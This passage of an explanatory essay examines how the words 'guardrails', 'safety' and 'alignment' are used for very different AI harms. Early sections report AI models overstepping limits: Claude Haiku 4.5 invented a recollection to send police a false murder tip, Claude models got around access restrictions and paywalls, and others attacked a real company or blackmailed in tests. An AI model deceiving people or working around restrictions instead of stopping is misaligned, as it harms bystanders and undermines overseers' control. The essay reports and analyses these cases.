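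It is unclear how firmly training on reasons instills good motives. The "reasons" were explanations that the assistant wrote for its reader, so a model could learn to produce them without being motivated by them. The tests cover a limited number of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't fully align a model. They also warn that training on scenarios close to a test can remove the bad behavior without fixing its cause, which then becomes harder to find. Of its released models, Anthropic had trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

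### The false murder tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. The test required it to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the killing and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description. The police say the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

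The case appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The report also describes Claude running commands on an outside server, getting data that required payment or an access token, and exceeding the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

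All this can be described as a failure of guardrails. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The list didn't mention forms in general, and because the test ran on the live internet, the mistake reached a real police department. If that is the problem, the remedies are longer lists, better monitoring and less access. Anthropic immediately took the most drastic of these steps by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

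Claude's behavior can equally be described as a failure of alignment. A person asked to try out some web pages would not need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. A person who finds that some data costs money usually understands that the owner wants to be paid. Claude treated the obstacles as part of its task. On this view, the remedy is to train the model to stop when it meets a restriction and to understand why it should. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic called its alignment training so far insufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

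The first remedy, disconnecting the model, is quick and easy to check. A disconnected model can't send anything to the police, whatever its motives. But companies sell these models as agents that use the web, so the restriction can't stay in place once customers use them. It also means testing the models under different conditions from those in which the problem appeared. The effects of training could remain in the product, but training is slow, and developers struggle to tell whether it has worked. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic rebuilt part of the most serious one as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world. Developers therefore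 already face a mild form of Carlsmith's problem of inferring how a model will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones.

An experiment in the September assessment helps show which description fits a given case. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it assumed was part of its exercise. When Anthropic replayed the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer boundary would have prevented much of the harm. With clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody has reported the same experiment for Haiku's tip. A rule against submitting forms might well have stopped the tip, which got through because of an omission in the instructions, but it wouldn't cover a false statement sent by email.

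## One word for offensive output, discrimination and extinction

People use "guardrails" to mean protection against a chatbot that prints a racial slur, a hiring tool that turns down qualified women, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals.

| Failure | Who is harmed | Usual cause | Would a filter fix it? | Can people correct it afterwards? |
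|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur from a chatbot | The people insulted, and the company's reputation | Hateful text in the training data, or a prompt that draws it out | Mostly | Yes, often within days |
| Biased hiring tool | Applicants it wrongly rejects | Past decisions that the tool learned to copy | No | Largely, if someone notices |
| Help with a biological weapon | Anyone the weapon reaches | Dangerous knowledge in the model, and a user who wants to kill | Often, unless the user gets around it | The model, yes; the deaths, no |
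| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Everyone | Training that fails to settle what the system aims at | Probably not | Perhaps never |

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text the models learned from. Cleaner training data, trained refusals and filters can therefore help with both, but they have to work much better for weapons instructions. If a filter misses a slur, the company can apologize and update the filter, but an update won't stop a virus that someone has already released.

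A filter would find nothing to block in the hiring tool's output. Suppose the tool invites 30% of qualified men to an interview and 20% of equally qualified women. Every rejection letter is polite, and the bias shows only when someone compares the two rates. If the tool learned from the company's past decisions, it may be good at predicting whom managers used to pick, but the company wanted to know who would do the job well. The insurer's complaints agent had the same kind of fault, and so would the superintelligence that alignment researchers fear. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objects that "misalignment" is a euphemism when a biased system damages someone's job prospects. The objection to the word's tone is fair, but the biased system does technically resemble the other two.

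The hiring error is much easier to correct. The employer can withdraw the tool, reopen the applications and pay compensation, provided the applicants find out. There may be no second attempt with a superintelligence. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, warns that people who hand control to an AI with somewhat different values "might not be able to get the keys back". Researchers don't know how close the AI's values would have to be to human ones.

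People disagree about vocabulary partly because they classify the same failures by different questions. Someone looking for a technical fix will group a chatbot that produces a slur with one that helps build a weapon, and a biased hiring tool with a misaligned superintelligence. The slur and the hiring tool belong together for someone asking whether people can recover from the failure.

### How "safety" came to cover all four

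Most of this quarrel has been about "safety", and the people involved mention guardrails in passing or not at all.

Social media companies had "trust and safety" teams before chatbots became popular. These teams moderated content, removing things like pornography and racist abuse. Meanwhile, a small group of researchers used "AI safety" to mean work on preventing catastrophe. By 2024 the two meanings of "safety" had merged. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, and that the new US AI Safety Institute was responsible for everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

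Each side has accused the other of changing the word's meaning. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks to make fair loans need different names. Yudkowsky guessed that people working on AI bias were broadening the vocabulary to stop work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that "AI safety" had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023.

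Krueger's history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) fits poorly with Yudkowsky's guess. Krueger says that the term "AI safety" caught on around 2015 as part of an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. If so, people worried about extinction were among the first to broaden the term.

When companies began selling chatbots that could embarrass them in front of millions of people, developers used much the same training to make a model follow instructions, avoid slurs and refuse to help with weapons. A chatbot may refuse to tell a dirty joke in nearly the same words it uses to refuse to help make a nerve agent.

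In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call efforts to avoid offending users "AI brand safety". They agree with Elon Musk that these efforts produce evasive chatbots and perhaps biased answers. But they think that whether a young AI talks like a corporate press office has little bearing on what it would pursue as a superintelligence. This is close to the complaint about "guardrails", because a company can get much better at brand safety without learning anything about how to control a superintelligence.

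"Little bearing" may be too strong. The insecure-code experiments suggest that training a model to be polite might also change its behavior in other areas. Nobody knows whether such effects would persist in a far more capable system.

The overlap also has a practical benefit. Far more people want pornography from a chatbot than want help making a pathogen, and developers can learn from their jailbreaks how easily a trained refusal fails, in a case where failure does less harm.

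### The fear of being mistaken for censors

Critics of the broad vocabulary expect it to do political harm. Someone who is told that an image generator refused to make a harmless picture for "safety" may stop listening when a researcher uses the same word about biological weapons. People worried about extinction were already raising this concern on their own forums in 2022, though their evidence was little more than a handful of angry tweets.

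By March 2024 the worry had come up at a meeting of a committee that advises the White House. One attendee told Albergotti that "safety" now covered both content moderation and bioweapons, and might come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion was deliberate and helped people who cared about diversity programmes.

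The prediction has partly come true. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of "censorship and regulations". FedScoop found that the center's main job appeared much the same.

A clearer example came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and threatened to blacklist the company. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying in January, "Department of War AI will not be woke." According to Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), AI experts say officials seem to use "woke AI" for any safety protection,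 as well as for the belief that chatbots have a liberal bias. Anthropic's two limits had nothing to do with offensive language. Security Management's headline, *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, used the other umbrella word, "guardrails," for them.

The Pentagon objected to the ban on mass surveillance that came with Claude, and the ban would have applied even if the model were perfectly neutral. Hegseth's critics tried to answer the charge of bias. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* (2026), a commentary published after the blacklisting, may be right to describe Claude as one of the most rigorously neutral models.

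It is hard to tell how much damage the shared vocabulary did here, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions from a supplier and would probably have wanted that whatever they were called. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and tech interests have used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concern about killer robots, unemployment and extinction, but he isn't sure how well this has worked.

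### Who is distracting whom

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, mostly from systems already in use. Some of them object to "alignment" at least as strongly as Yudkowsky objects to the broad use of "safety". A 2023 article in The Conversation argues that the word casts AI companies as protecting the public from rogue machines, even though these companies are building systems that may well do harm. It also argues that public debate and democratic institutions should settle which risks and values count, and that treating alignment as a technical problem leaves that decision to technologists.

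Bristow and colleagues describe how each side criticizes the other. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and regulators' attention away from people whom algorithms are already hurting, and that it helps companies by making their products sound powerful. Researchers worried about extinction say that ethics researchers dismiss the danger without good arguments, and that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

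Bristow and colleagues call the split between the camps a "false binary" because many people hold views from both sides or neither, and both camps distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules. They still consider the disagreement real, and they trace much of it to different estimates of probability. One camp expects that, if progress continues, people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the other thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values, since one gives great weight to the number of people affected, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who already bear the greatest burdens.

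Using one word for these problems can hide their differences for a while. One senator may support "AI guardrails" to get audits of hiring software, and another to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They can agree until they have to write the bill or divide the budget.

The claim about distraction can be partly tested. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't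 displace other worries in the short run, but weaker evidence about grants, careers and legislators' time, which are much of what ethics researchers complain about.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. However, 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields. Matching a keyword is weak evidence of knowledge, but it suggests that more people know something about both subjects than the co-authorship figures imply.

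Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a single field of AI safety that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They argue, on practical grounds, that a field will prevent more harm by choosing projects according to how much harm they prevent than by automatically favouring work on catastrophes. One objection is that work on catastrophes would then lose out. They suspect it would, but reply that it would lose out only if it deserved to.

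That argument is sound if people can agree on how much harm each project would prevent. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it near zero will rank the same projects very differently, whatever they call the field. Albergotti raises a practical objection to making one body responsible for all these problems, asking readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Researchers who study hate speech and bomb instructions could usefully share their methods, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, without the same officials having to regulate both.

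### Looking for a better word

One proposed replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", is hard to misunderstand, but many people thought it too odd to spread. In the comments on *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), one person recommends using it wherever readers will tolerate it. Another replies that the name would make journalists take the danger less seriously, and prefers "AI as an extinction risk". Krueger uses "x-safety", short for existential safety, which is less silly but means little to outsiders.

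Grietzer lists six problems that people now call "the alignment problem", although "alignment" was supposed to be the more exact term. The six include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, getting it to do tasks as specified, and making sure that AI is good for society in the long run. For many mainstream researchers, any progress on getting AI to do tasks as specified counts as alignment work. People worried about takeover often see the same work as ordinary product development labelled as safety work.

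Krueger dates the change to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, which could do many tasks but didn't follow instructions. Alignment techniques made it usable, and "alignment" became a name for getting language models to do what people want. Some researchers defend a modest meaning. Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. Krueger objects that these confusions all make the situation look better than it is. For example, a company that calls its model aligned usually means that the model seems aligned, because nobody has a reliable way to check.

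In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When the institute opened in 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks, including social harms, according to eWeek. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that his department dealt with bias and free speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

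The narrower name did separate weapons from moderation, as critics of the broad word wanted, but people worried about discrimination lost out. It also fits extinction imperfectly, because "security" suggests a human enemy, and the announcement lists things that criminals and attackers might do with AI without mentioning systems that escape human control. The word doesn't protect anyone from the charge of censorship either. Four months later, Lutnick complained that censorship had been going on "under the guise of national security".

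Anthony Aguirre, who runs the existential-risk group Future of Life Institute, suggested to Albergotti that people say what they are worried about: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." They could also name the measure. A company could say that its filter blocks a list of slurs, or that each year an outside auditor compares its hiring tool's rejection rates for men and women. For biological weapons, it could say that it has tried "unlearning", a method of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and report how often experts still got useful help from the model.

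Naming each harm separately has drawbacks. Anthropic named the uses it wouldn't allow, and officials called the limits "woke" anyway. A law that lists harms may miss one that nobody thought of, and an institute that studies twenty harms still needs a name. Another commenter on Grietzer's post compares "alignment" to "ethics", a broad label that still indicates roughly what someone works on.

But naming the measure makes it hard to hide that a problem is unsolved. A politician can promise guardrails against a superintelligence with the wrong goals as easily as against slurs. If asked which measure would protect against such a superintelligence, the politician could propose a ban on building one or point to research that hasn't yet succeeded.
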